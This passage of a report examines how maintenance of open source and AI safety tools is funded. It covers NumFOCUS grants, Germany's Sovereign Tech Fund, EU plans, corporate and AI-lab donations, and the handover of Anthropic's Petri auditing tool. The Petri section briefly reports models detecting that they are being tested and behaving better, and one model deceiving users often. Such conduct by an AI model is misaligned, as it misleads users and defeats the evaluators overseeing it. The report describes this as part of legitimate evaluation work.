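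The 10 December minutes also suggest that some projects had negative balances, which hindered a move to a new payment platform. When a project spends more than it has, the sponsor must cover the difference with other money, at least for a while. NumFOCUS has half a million dollars in free reserves, so it can't cover large shortfalls.

Leah Silen, the executive director, left the same year after a six-month transition. In her farewell message on the NumFOCUS site, she credited the transition with a new governance model and a restructured small grants programme. Jim Weiss filled in until her successor, Rachel Kerestes, started in August. Under Kerestes, NumFOCUS brought in a specialist in nonprofit law to review its contracting and began looking for a finance and operations chief. The board approved a 2026 budget and asked for quarterly financial reports, according to its minutes of *03 December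 2025*. Some projects objected to the new procedures, and NumFOCUS planned to tell them that it was trying to comply with tax law and reduce risk.

NumFOCUS's minutes of 2 July 2025 record a committee's view that each new sponsored project increases NumFOCUS's net costs, and a suggestion that applicants should already have funding. The board let that year's applications go ahead. Small libraries are the ones a sponsor can least afford to take on, because a sponsor paid by percentage earns almost nothing from a project with little money, though the project still needs contracts and tax advice.

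Sponsored projects risk losing money because the sponsor holds their funds, though nothing in these minutes suggests that this has happened at NumFOCUS. In 2025 the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a sponsor of community groups in Philadelphia, froze payments to dozens of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outside audit found the federation had lost more than $426,000 belonging to 24 groups.

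### What a small development grant buys

NumFOCUS also raises money from individual donors and corporate sponsors for small development grants, which sponsored and affiliated projects can apply for three times a year. According to NumFOCUS's *Small Development Grants*, these fund work that projects might not otherwise manage, such as improving usability, building a community or getting a major release out sooner. A major release can contain both repairs and new functions, so the grants can pay for new development as well as maintenance.

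NumFOCUS's small development grants are limited to $10,000 per proposal, according to *NumFOCUS Small Development Grants*, a BuildNest listing for students. The money can go to a contractor or a university, or directly to expenses such as flights to a workshop. Under terms reproduced by pyhf, a particle physics library that has applied for these grants, projects have a year for the work and then up to three months to report on it.

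How much of a maintainer's time this buys depends on a few assumptions:

- The project receives the full $10,000.
- NumFOCUS charges its usual 15 percent of direct costs. Its guide applies the fee to "all grants", but may not mean the ones it makes itself.
- A full-time developer costs $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month. This is a round figure assumed for an experienced developer in the United States.
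- All the money left after the fee pays for the developer's time.

After the fee, $10,000 ÷ 1.15 = $8,696 is left, which pays for about three weeks of work by a maintainer who costs $150,000 a year. Without the fee, it would pay for three and a half weeks. A maintainer who costs $60,000 a year, perhaps in a country with lower wages, could work for about seven and a half weeks after the fee. The average Essential Open Source Software for Science grant of $272,000 would pay for nearly 19 months at $150,000 a year, after the same fee.

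Three weeks of funded work is enough to rewrite a manual or finish a delayed release. Spread over a year, it comes to about two hours a week, which is too little to review contributions and answer users on a busy library. The grants are useful for jobs with a clear end, but most maintenance is ongoing.

### The Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation also hosts open source projects, but relies heavily on corporate members. It runs separate foundations for groups of related projects, and companies can join these too. One of them, the Agentic AI Foundation, added 43 members in spring 2026, according to OSS Funded's newsletter *Issue #8* (2026). The same issue reports that Block, a payments company, had donated its AI agent Goose to the Linux Foundation.

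Membership fees suit maintenance better than grants do, because companies can renew them for as long as they need the software. Software for building AI agents can attract dozens of members, but an interpretability library used mainly by academics probably can't.

Projects may also have less say over the money. *Open source finances* (Robertson, 2026) compared eight open source organisations and found none that let people outside the board vote on the annual budget. One of the eight was the OpenJS Foundation, a JavaScript organisation associated with the Linux Foundation. Its council of project representatives can approve spending only from funds delegated to the project. At NumFOCUS, a project's lead decides how to spend its balance, within the terms of any grant, but the project usually has to raise that money itself.

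### The Farama Foundation

The Farama Foundation is a nonprofit that maintains tools for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its main library, Gymnasium, is the successor to OpenAI's Gym. Gymnasium provides a standard way to connect a learning program to an environment, the simulated world in which the program acts, so researchers can try one program in many environments without rewriting it.

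Much of the Farama Foundation's work counts as maintenance under the strict rule. Its *About* page lists fixing bugs, speeding up core libraries and keeping older environments compatible with them. The page also reports more than 400 million installations across the foundation's libraries, 12 core members who lead the work and over 800 contributors.

It is much harder to find out who pays. The page names no funders, and the donations visible elsewhere are tiny. In June 2026 the Farama Foundation was receiving $1 a week from a single patron on Liberapay, a donation site. Two years earlier, it had listed nine GitHub sponsors to date. Its page on Every.org, another donation site, shows one supporter. Farama has separate donation levels for organisations, so companies may be giving larger sums in private.

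Farama does not publish a count of paid staff either. The 12 core members may be volunteers, contractors or people whose employers let them do the work. In 2024 the GitHub page listed two maintainers for Gymnasium itself, with no indication of whether they were paid. Farama asks for donations to "help fund full-time engineering", so it probably has fewer full-time engineers than it wants.

None of this money visibly goes to an AI safety environment; the environments Farama mentions are robotics simulations and video games. Safety researchers whose test environments use Gymnasium still benefit for free when Farama repairs Gymnasium. Those repairs help with experiments on reinforcement learning agents, but probably do little for tests of language models, which more often run on evaluation frameworks such as Inspect.

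## Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and public contracts for maintenance

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund uses public money to hire developers to work on open source software. It agrees on a set of tasks with a project's developers, signs a contract and pays as they deliver. The fund pays for work on the code itself, whereas NSF's PESOSE mostly supports the organisations around software. Developers anywhere in the world can apply. The fund concentrates on what it calls base technologies, such as programming languages, package installers and encryption libraries, which other software needs in order to run.

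### From pilot to federal agency

The German economics ministry launched the fund in 2022 to make open source software more secure and resilient, according to Shiah, in *The Sovereign Tech Fund is becoming permanent and an independent organization*. A serious flaw in Log4j, a library that volunteers maintained and that governments and companies worldwide relied on, had made the idea more urgent. The ministry commissioned a feasibility study, and parliament then allotted €3.5 million a year, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal. The budget soon exceeded that amount, with €1.3 million for the last months of 2022 and €11.5 million for 2023, according to the fund's evaluation of its pilot phase.

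SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, hosted the fund during the pilot. The fund is now a program of the Sovereign Tech Agency, a limited company that belongs to SPRIND. When the new agency took over, it reported that the fund had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies. The project list, *Technologies and Projects*, has since grown to 108 technologies and €37.3 million, which averages about €345,000 per technology and roughly €10 million a year since October 2022. The agency considers 195 technologies worth the investment.

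The agency is permanent, but its income depends on the federal budget. When Germany went into the 2025 election without a budget for that year, the agency warned applicants that decisions could take several months longer than usual.

### What the agency buys

The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open*, whose terms date from 2025, sets a minimum of €50,000 for the proposed work. The code must carry a free licence, and no other public body may already be paying for the same activities. The agency does not finance prototypes and isn't looking for software that people use directly, such as messaging apps and file storage services.

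Reviewers for the Sovereign Tech Fund consider how many other programs use the technology and which parts of society rely on it. They also favour important work that lacks other funding, whereas reviewers for Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS) asked how a team would keep going after its grant. The German agency also checks that the plan is realistic and that the applicants belong to the software's community or have its endorsement.

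An application then goes through three stages:

- The agency checks the formal requirements and reviews the application, which takes up to 10 weeks.
- A program manager works out the details with the applicants, and outside experts give their views, which takes up to 8 weeks.
- The agency carries out a legal review and draws up the contract, which takes up to another 8 weeks.

The Sovereign Tech Fund takes about six months from application to contract, compared with seven and a half months from letter of intent to first payment under EOSS. Teams can apply at any time, without waiting for an annual deadline.

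The agency and the developers agree on milestones and scope while they prepare the contract, according to a question-and-answer page from the Sovereign Tech Fund. The developers later send invoices with reports on their work, and payment can take up to 30 days after the agency approves them. At the end, the developers write a final report on the investment's effects, the problems they met and the next steps for the software, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

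Payment after delivery protects taxpayers, but the contractor has to cover wages until it is paid. A small organisation that pays two developers €8,000 a month each and reaches a milestone every three months would have spent €48,000 by the time it sends the invoice, and €64,000 by the time it is paid if that takes another month. A software company can probably manage that, but a fiscal sponsor with thin reserves, such as NumFOCUS, would struggle to carry many such contracts at once.

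A contract also needs tasks that someone can describe in advance, which suits some kinds of maintenance better than others. The agency has paid the OpenSSL Foundation to fix vulnerabilities and get through its backlog faster. It has also paid Apache Arrow, a library for handling large tables of data, to improve its build and testing systems. Both count as maintenance under the strict rule. But the agency has also funded wondermagick, a replacement for the image program ImageMagick written in a programming language that prevents many security faults. Although wondermagick is meant to improve security, it is a new program, so only part of the €37.3 million went to maintenance.

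### KDE's contract for 2026 and 2027

One of the agency's larger recent contracts is with KDE, the community that makes the Plasma desktop for Linux. The contract is a good example because its price and main tasks are public, though it isn't for research software.

The agency is paying KDE €1,285,200 over 2026 and 2027. According to *KDE Receiving Over 1.2 Million EUR Investment From Sovereign Tech Fund* (Larabel, 2026), the work includes better systems for testing Plasma and the KDE Linux operating system, fault recovery for Plasma, improvements to backup and restore, and more features for KDE Linux. KDE (2026) says the aim is more reliable and secure core infrastructure, including the code beneath its communication services. The contract covers both maintenance, such as the testing systems, and new development, such as the added features.

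The total of €1,285,200 equals €1,080,000 plus Germany's 19 percent value-added tax. If the agency calculated it that way, KDE has €1.08 million to spend on the work, enough to pay about five developers €100,000 a year each for two years. The tax would also fit a purchase of services better than a grant.

KDE announced the contract in May 2026 and has until the end of 2027 to finish, so there is no final result yet. Even then, outsiders may find it hard to judge whether KDE delivered what the agency ordered, because they would need to see the milestones. When the news came out, GamingOnLinux's *KDE gets over €1 million in funding from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2026) noted that the fund's page gave few details.

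Details of the funded work can also be missing for research software. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *GFortran* page gave a price for work on this compiler, which turns Fortran code into programs that scientists can run, but had only a placeholder for the description of the work. Other recipients have published more themselves. Jovanovic (2026), in *The Sovereign Tech Fund invests in Scala*, announced a two-year investment in the Scala programming language. Dickison (2026), in *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*, announced a further investment in the FreeBSD operating system.

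| Project | Amount | Period | Purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | €1,285,200 | 2026–2027 | Testing, recovery, backup and new features | Mixed |
| FreeBSD | €464,160 | Announced December 2026 | Better handling of demanding business uses | Unclear |
| Scala | €377,300 | Two years | Security, maintenance and ease of use for developers | Mostly maintenance |
| GFortran | €360,000 | 2024–2025 | Modern, efficient features for scientific computing | Probably new development |

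All four amounts are larger than the average EOSS grant of $272,000, and KDE's is several times larger.

### Paying maintainers for their time

Milestones don't work well for answering users, reviewing contributions or fixing bugs as people report them. The agency has a separate program for this work, the Sovereign Tech Fellowship, which pays maintainers themselves. It began in 2025 with a one-year pilot for six people.

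Hugo van Kemenade was one of the six. He worked mainly on CPython, the standard version of the Python language, and was release manager for Python 3.14 and 3.15, as he explains in *I'm excited to join the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. A release manager decides what goes into each version and when it comes out. Python's developers will support these versions until 2030 and 2031, so a one-year fellowship covers only a small part of the job.

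In 2025 he opened 901 pull requests (proposed changes to code) and closed 446 issues (reports of bugs and other problems), according to his later post, *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. These counts probably include work outside the fellowship, and they don't measure how useful the changes were. A contract would probably have been awkward for this kind of work, because nobody could have listed the 446 issues as milestones at the start of the year. Instead, the fellows met once a month and summarised what they had done.

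The Sovereign Tech Agency's 2026 application form is for individual maintainers, community managers and technical writers who can sign a contract in their own name. The code and documentation they work on must be free for others to use, change and share, and they may not bill anyone else for the same activities. Companies can't apply for money to employ or hire fellows.

Under these terms, the maintainer of a small research library can apply without a university or a fiscal sponsor. But the program is for maintainers of critical technologies, so the lead developer of an interpretability library with a few thousand users would have a hard time competing with someone who manages Python releases.

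### How the money reaches a safety tool

No AI safety tool appears among the projects named on the agency's list, so the agency has probably not funded one directly. Its money reaches safety research through dependencies. TransformerLens, the interpretability library, is at one end of the following chain:

TransformerLens → NumPy → OpenBLAS → Sovereign Tech Fund

NumPy is a Python library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, and TransformerLens lists it as a dependency. NumPy usually uses OpenBLAS to perform matrix calculations quickly on many kinds of processor. Quansight Labs, whose developers worked on a grant for both projects, describes OpenBLAS as fundamental to NumPy but invisible to end users.

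The OpenBLAS project lists funding from the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2023 and 2024, after two Chan Zuckerberg Initiative grants between 2019 and 2021. The German agency says the purpose is to keep fast linear algebra available to everyone. If OpenBLAS computed wrong results on a new processor, a safety researcher's analysis could be wrong even if TransformerLens had no bugs. The maintainers of TransformerLens can't easily prevent that themselves, so they benefit when someone pays to maintain OpenBLAS.

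The benefit is smaller than the diagram suggests, because TransformerLens does most of its heavy calculation through another library, PyTorch, often on graphics chips that don't use OpenBLAS. A fault in OpenBLAS would be more likely to affect the statistics and charts a researcher produces afterwards.

Other funded projects matter more to safety tools. TransformerLens and the evaluation framework Inspect are written in Python. The agency is paying the Python Software Foundation to improve the security of CPython and of PyPI, the site from which most people install Python packages. An attacker who slipped harmful code into a popular package on PyPI could reach many safety researchers at once. TransformerLens also depends indirectly on Apache Arrow, another funded project, because it loads text datasets through a Hugging Face library that uses Arrow.

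What would break without the work is a better measure of these contracts' value to AI safety than a share of the money. A share would be misleading because Python has millions of users, so safety researchers' proportional part would be almost nothing, yet they get the full benefit of every security fix. Measured by what would break, Python's security matters a great deal to safety tools, and OpenBLAS matters somewhat less.

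None of this pays anyone to review changes to TransformerLens or make it work with new models.

### Plans for a European fund

Several European organisations want a larger, EU-wide version of the German fund. A July 2025 feasibility study by Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues recommended at least €350 million over seven years for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund. That is €50 million a year, about five times the German fund's yearly average so far. In OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), 50 organisations ask the EU to make the fund a priority in its 2028–2034 budget. They include Mozilla, Mercedes-Benz, GitHub and the open source office of the physics laboratory CERN. Many of the signatories make or sell open source software and could gain from the fund. GitHub also helped pay for the feasibility study.

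Five countries, including Germany and France, set up a consortium for shared digital infrastructure in October 2025. Its first projects include a pilot of the EU Sovereign Tech Fund with the Sovereign Tech Agency, according to the French government's *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). The pilot is already under way, and the EU and the German agency are funding it together. Until 30 November 2026, the agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* invited people anywhere in the world to name up to three important projects and explain what threatened those projects. The agency will use the answers to design the pilot, but the survey was not an application for funding.

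In June 2026 the European Commission acknowledged that its €800 million for open source under the current budget lacked a strategic focus on long-term sustainability. It proposed an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support the maintenance and security of essential components, but did not give a sum for it with the proposal. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, regards the proposal as an answer to its call for a European fund. It isn't clear yet whether the pilot will grow into the new instrument or run alongside it.

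Panellists at a Brussels summit in November 2026 said that long-term maintenance mechanisms still had to be built (NGI Commons, *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026*, 2026). Even if lawmakers accept the €350 million proposal, the budget it depends on doesn't begin until 2028.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund is separate from the similarly named €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund proposed in the EU, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. The equity fund would invest in companies, so it wouldn't pay volunteers or nonprofits to maintain free software.

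### Do security aims leave research tools out?

Funds with these aims may pass over research software. The German agency asks applicants how sectors such as education, health care, energy, journalism and industry use their technology, but its examples do not include science. The Commission's examples of critical components are operating systems, web servers, private network software and containers, which package programs so that they run on different machines. In an annex to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the Commission also proposes to measure what share of the software on a list of critical dependencies gets support from the new instrument. Officials who have to improve that share would have little reason to fund software that isn't on the list.

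Supporters of public funding can reply that shared software infrastructure benefits everyone, including scientists, and the German fund's record supports this. The fund has paid for work on Fortran, the statistical language R, OpenBLAS, and conda and Mamba, which install scientific software. It chose these projects as infrastructure, but scientists would be worse off without them.

But the reply applies only to software that many fields share. An interpretability library has a few specialised users, and few other programs depend on it, so it would score poorly on the agency's first criterion, however important its users' research is. Better foundations also do not provide the constant work such a library needs to keep up with new AI models.

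An evaluation framework might have a better chance of funding. Hospitals and public authorities could use one to test AI systems before relying on them, which would help show the agency that the framework matters to society. The European survey also allows for tools that serve a single sector. The German agency won't fund work that another funder already covers, so Inspect's developers would have to propose work outside their British government funding. A government that relies on a safety tool itself has a more direct reason to pay for its maintenance. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has contracted for the maintenance of Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks that run on Inspect.

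## How companies and AI labs pay: sponsorship, staff time and donated projects

Companies that rely on free software have much the same reason to pay for its upkeep as governments do. The five main ways they support it are employing maintainers, giving cash, donating their own services, paying membership fees to a foundation, and handing a project they built to a new owner. Each differs in who decides what work gets done and in what remains if the company loses interest.

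| Form of support | Who controls the work | If the company's priorities change |
|---|---|---|
| Employing maintainers | The employer, as far as the project's other maintainers agree | It reassigns the staff or lays them off |
| Cash sponsorship | Usually the maintainer | Payments stop, and the maintainer needs other income |
| Free services or model access | The maintainer, within what the service can do | Access ends, and the project pays or goes without |
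| Foundation membership | The foundation, whose board may include large members | The company leaves, but other members keep paying |
| Transfer to a new owner | The new owner | The project can continue if the new owner has money |

### Staff time

Salaries are probably the largest part of company support, but they rarely show up in funding totals because nobody records them as grants or donations. Posit, a data analysis software company, pays its engineers to develop free programs such as RStudio and Quarto. An employed maintainer has steady pay and time to learn the code, which are hard to offer on a one-year grant. But the employer sets her tasks and can move her from fixing old bugs to building features for its customers.

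The job also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Microsoft employed a team for about four years to make Python faster, then ended its support in May 2025 and laid off several of the developers. Python carried on because it has many other developers. A small interpretability library whose only paid maintainer worked at an AI lab might have nobody to take over. A developer behind ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open source packages, recalls in *The Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that a fair number of good efforts wound down when a grant ended or a sponsor changed priorities.

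### Cash, and who gets it

Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, gives unusually large sums. Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, reports that the company raised its open source budget from $750,000 to $1 million this year and split the money among maintainers and foundations. At $150,000 per developer, $1 million would pay six or seven developers for a year.

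Most gifts are much smaller. Prefect, which makes software for running data pipelines, gave $40,000 to 12 recipients in 2026 (Streed, 2026, *Prefect's open source sponsorship*). The average gift, $3,333, pays for a little over a week of a developer's time. Prefect had 20 engineers, so it gave $2,000 per developer, the minimum under the Open Source Pledge, a public commitment by companies.

Prefect chose its recipients based on what its own products depend on. It grouped packages by maintainer so that it could sponsor the person rather than each package. The list includes SQLAlchemy, which connects programs to databases, and pytest, which many research projects use to test their code. Posit likewise gave more than $290,900 to individual contributors to projects such as R Markdown and pandoc, which both convert documents between formats, and another $10,000 to the foundation behind the R language.

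When companies choose to fund the software they depend on, money reaches libraries that a grant panel might never notice. But a company that sells data pipelines has no reason to run an interpretability library, so the obvious corporate donors for AI safety tools are the AI labs.

OpenAI committed more than $160,000 to maintainers in June 2026 through GitHub Sponsors, a service for paying developers directly. That would employ one developer for about 13 months. It is roughly a sixth of what Sentry gave, although OpenAI is a much larger company. The sum is still large for GitHub Sponsors. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that sponsors have paid $100 million to more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations, an average of about $1,400 each since the service began.

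### Free access to models

OpenAI's $1 million Codex Open Source Fund is more than six times as large as its GitHub commitment, but it pays in credits for using OpenAI's models. Each project can get up to $25,000, according to *Codex Open Source Fund* (2026), a post on a personal blog, so the fund would cover 40 projects if each got the maximum.

In March 2026 OpenAI also began offering core maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, including its coding agent Codex. Anthropic had announced an offer of six months of Claude Max about a week earlier. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) reports that both subscriptions cost $200 a month, so each gift is worth $1,200 at list price.

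Both companies favour popular projects. Anthropic asked for at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, or a million downloads from NPM, the main site for JavaScript packages. A safety library written in Python would have to rely on its stars. OpenAI didn't publish a threshold, but it asks applicants about their project's stars, downloads and importance. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro and Codex* reports that projects can apply without meeting every criterion if they play an important role, which gives a small safety tool a better chance.

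Credits are worth less to a maintainer than the same amount of cash, because she can't pay rent with them and can spend them only with the company that gave them. They probably cost the company less than their list price, and some maintainers will become paying customers after six free months.

Evaluation software is a partial exception, because its maintainers need to call commercial models to check that their code still works. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for a tool that tests how models behave, warns that a full default run takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". Credits that cover this are nearly as useful as cash, at least for testing the donor's own models.

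Anthropic has combined credits and cash on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it offered up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model to organisations looking for security flaws in important software. It also donated $2.5 million to security programmes at the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Large technology companies could use the credits too, so the 25 to 1 ratio of credits to cash is a poor guide to what open source maintainers received.

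### Money through foundations

Labs also give to the foundations that look after programming languages. OpenAI joined the Rust Foundation as a Platinum member in June 2026 and promised $600,000 in total (Rust Foundation, 2026). The sum covers the membership fee, support for maintainers and other Rust programmes, but the announcement doesn't give the split. In *On OpenAI's Support for Rust* (Lorusso, 2026), the foundation presents membership as a way for companies to support the maintainers who build the language and the software around it.

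OpenAI also got a seat on the foundation's board, held by its employee Predrag Gruevski. He maintains cargo-semver-checks, a tool that warns Rust developers when a new version of their code would break other people's programs. He knows what maintainers need, but he also represents a company with its own interests in the language. Other board members can outvote him, so OpenAI has less control than it would over developers it employed.

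Anthropic has promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. Google gave the same foundation more than $350,000 in 2021, and part of it paid a developer to work full-time on CPython for a year. Meta then paid for the second year. Because the foundation employed the developer, Google did not control whether the job continued, and the foundation could look for another sponsor and keep the same person.

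Like Germany's contracts, these gifts help AI safety tools by supporting software the tools depend on. TransformerLens, for example, relies on Python and on a Hugging Face library, written largely in Rust, that splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads. But the foundations decide how to spend the money, and they have no particular reason to spend it on software for safety research.

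### Safety Gym: a release without upkeep

OpenAI built Safety Gym, released it in November 2019 with a paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, and then left it to others. The tool is a set of simulated environments for reinforcement learning in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without running into hazards. The software counts collisions and other violations separately from the reward, so researchers can see whether an agent gets better at its task by taking more risks.

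OpenAI paid for Safety Gym's design, code and first experiments. The repository is still online, but it is marked "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". The code also requires a particular version of mujoco-py, OpenAI's connector to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and OpenAI no longer maintains mujoco-py either. To run Safety Gym today, a researcher has to recreate a software setup from around 2019 or repair the code.

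In 2023 Ji, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at Peking University published Safety-Gymnasium, which repaired the environments for all users by rebuilding them on current MuJoCo software and the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium. They also added tasks, including some where the agent sees through a camera. Under the strict rule, the project is only partly maintenance, because getting the old tasks to run again counts but the camera tasks are new development.

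The research community therefore got a working tool back about four years after the first release, and another institution paid for it. Like OpenAI, many labs publish code to accompany a paper without promising to support it. A clear label is better than silence, because users then know not to wait for a fix. Still, a few days of a developer's time each year would probably have kept the original running for much longer. OpenAI evidently had the money to build Safety Gym, so the lack of upkeep seems to reflect priorities more than cost.

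### How Anthropic handed over Petri

Anthropic built Petri to find worrying behaviour in AI models. Each test uses three models. An "auditor" receives a short description of a situation, called a seed, then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. The tested model, or "target", responds for up to 30 turns. A "judge" then reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception or flattery. In one seed, the auditor plays someone in a manic episode to test whether the target encourages them.

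Anthropic released Petri as open source in October 2025, after testing it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions (Anthropic's *Petri*). Much of the development took place in two training programmes for researchers, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Safety software is often written this way, which puts its maintenance at risk because fellows move on when their programme ends.

Petri soon needed upkeep. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes changes to help keep the tool working as the interfaces to commercial models change, which is adaptive maintenance. The company also rewrote old seeds because many models had started to detect that they were being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds and a filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor together cut this awareness by a median of 47 percent.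 Rewriting a seed so that it keeps measuring the same thing is also maintenance, even though no code was broken. The 70 new seeds in the same release count as a new benchmark.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software, including work on Inspect. The move made technical sense, because Petri already ran on Inspect. Several things changed:

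- The code now lives in a Meridian Labs repository, where Meridian Labs publishes Petri 3.0 and still keeps version 2.0 available for people whose own programs would break under the new one.
- Meridian Labs develops Petri together with the red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses) of the UK AI Security Institute, and credits Anthropic's alignment team with the original work.
- Bloom, a related Anthropic tool that tests a single behaviour in depth, moved as well, according to the blog Useful Machines.

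Anthropic said it transferred Petri to make it independent of any AI lab, so that people inside and outside the industry would trust the results. It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. IT Brief New Zealand describes the transfer as part of a wider debate over who should control the tools that assess AI models.

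The comparison is limited, because a project donated to the Linux Foundation joins an organisation with income from membership fees. When Anthropic announced the Petri transfer, it mentioned no money, and no staff who would move to Meridian Labs or keep working on Petri from inside Anthropic. It said it was handing over "development" but didn't mention the copyright or the name. Anthropic may well have given money or staff time without announcing it. If it didn't, the cost of keeping Petri working passed to Meridian Labs, a young nonprofit, and partly to British taxpayers through the red team's work.

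Petri is nonetheless in a much better position than Safety Gym was. It changed owners seven months after release, while people were still using it, and it has a named owner that publishes new versions. Anthropic also has its own reason to want Petri maintained, because it has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Who funds Meridian Labs?

Meridian Labs, formally Meridian Research Labs, is a US charity that J.J. Allaire co-founded in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*. Allaire has extensive experience maintaining free scientific software. He founded RStudio, the company now called Posit, and later led the development of Inspect at the UK AI Security Institute.

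It is much less clear who pays. Neither Anthropic nor Meridian Labs names a funder in the announcement or in Petri's documentation, and the encyclopedia article doesn't either. US charities normally have to file public tax returns every year. Meridian Labs' returns should eventually show its income and top salaries, but a charity can usually leave its donors' names out of the public copy.

Similar names make the search harder. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian* records a grant of $957,080, but the money went to a shared workspace in Cambridge, England. The Meridian Institute, which once ran a research fund for AI companies, is a third organisation.

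The size of the staff matters as much as the source of the money. Allaire's account on PyPI lists 15 packages, including Inspect, the transcript reader Scout and add-ons for Petri. He has permission to publish these packages, but others may write much of the code. If much of the work does depend on him, a gap in Meridian Labs' funding could affect most of this set of tools, which governments and several AI companies use.

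### Should AI labs pay for the tools that test them?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that AI companies shouldn't judge the safety of their own models (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Fortune, 2026). He founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced AI models. A lab that pays for auditors' software could gain some of the influence that outside audits are supposed to remove.

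Petri 2.0 shows why this worries people. Anthropic ran its own tool on its own models and its competitors', and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. There is no sign that Anthropic tilted the results. It used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and published the code so that others could check. But xAI could reasonably complain that one rival built the test and that rivals' models scored it.

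A donor can influence a tool without falsifying anything, by choosing which work to pay for. The tool might then support the donor's own models on the day they come out and a competitor's a month later. Maintainers who depend on one lab for their salaries may also hesitate to add a scenario that makes its models look bad. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because even by reading all the code they couldn't tell what the maintainers decided not to write.

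The case for making AI labs pay is also strong. They are among the heaviest users of these tools and can easily afford the upkeep. The free-rider problem that stops a thousand laboratories from sharing a $40,000 bill is much weaker for AI labs, since one that tests every new model may save more by having a working tool than the whole cost of maintaining it. If AI labs pay nothing, charities and taxpayers subsidise quality control for some of the richest companies in the world, and when that money runs short, the tools break for independent researchers too. University groups often can't rebuild a broken tool themselves, as an AI lab can in private.

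Some charitable money is also tied to the labs. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from people who work at AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year in new safety funding that depends on two stock market listings. Donors whose wealth comes from AI shares have a financial stake in the industry, even if they have no say over what a lab does.

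When companies pool their contributions, it is harder for any one of them to influence how the money is spent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have supported the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has more than $10 million, together with several philanthropic donors. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The four companies founded the Forum, so the corporate donors are now closer to the fund's decisions.

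A government can put more distance between companies and the work they fund. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic is also a backer. Both funds pay for research rather than maintenance, but a pooled fund for upkeep could work the same way.

It would also help if labs paid only for the parts of a testing tool that give them little chance to affect the scores. One such part is the code that sends a prompt to a model and saves the reply, and outsiders can check that repairs to it work. Donors have much more chance to affect the scores when they pay for choosing the scenarios and writing the scoring rules. A lab could pay Meridian Labs to keep Petri compatible with every major company's models, under a published multi-year contract, while other funders pay for the scenarios and scoring. The lab would still have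 some influence, because Meridian Labs would want the contract renewed, but less than if it employed the maintainers. Petri would also have income that didn't depend on anyone's interest in new research.

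## What funding does for the software that receives it

Companies, governments and charities pay for upkeep because they expect the money to keep software working. It is hard to check whether it does, because funders don't choose projects at random. Counting how many funded projects are still active five years later isn't enough, since some might have lasted without the money. Only a few researchers have found ways around this problem.

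### Why funded projects look healthier than they should

Most funders look for signs of health before they pay. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative chose projects for Essential Open Source Software for Science partly because many scientists already used them. Individual donors do much the same. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that developers who receive donations are more active than those who don't. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap in late 2018, before GitHub's donation service existed, so the donations can't have caused it.

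An invented example shows how far a comparison of funded and unfunded libraries can mislead. Suppose 50 libraries are healthy and 50 are struggling, and over five years 90 percent of the healthy ones and 40 percent of the struggling ones survive. A funder gives 20 grants, all to healthy libraries, and the money has no effect. Eighteen of the 20 funded libraries survive, or 90 percent. Among the other 80 libraries, 27 healthy and 20 struggling ones survive, or 59 percent, so the grants seem to have raised survival by 31 percentage points.

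The bias can also make funding look less effective than it is. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund favours important work that lacks other funding, so it may pick some projects that are likely to decline. If half of those recovered, the fund would have done well, but its projects might still look worse than average.

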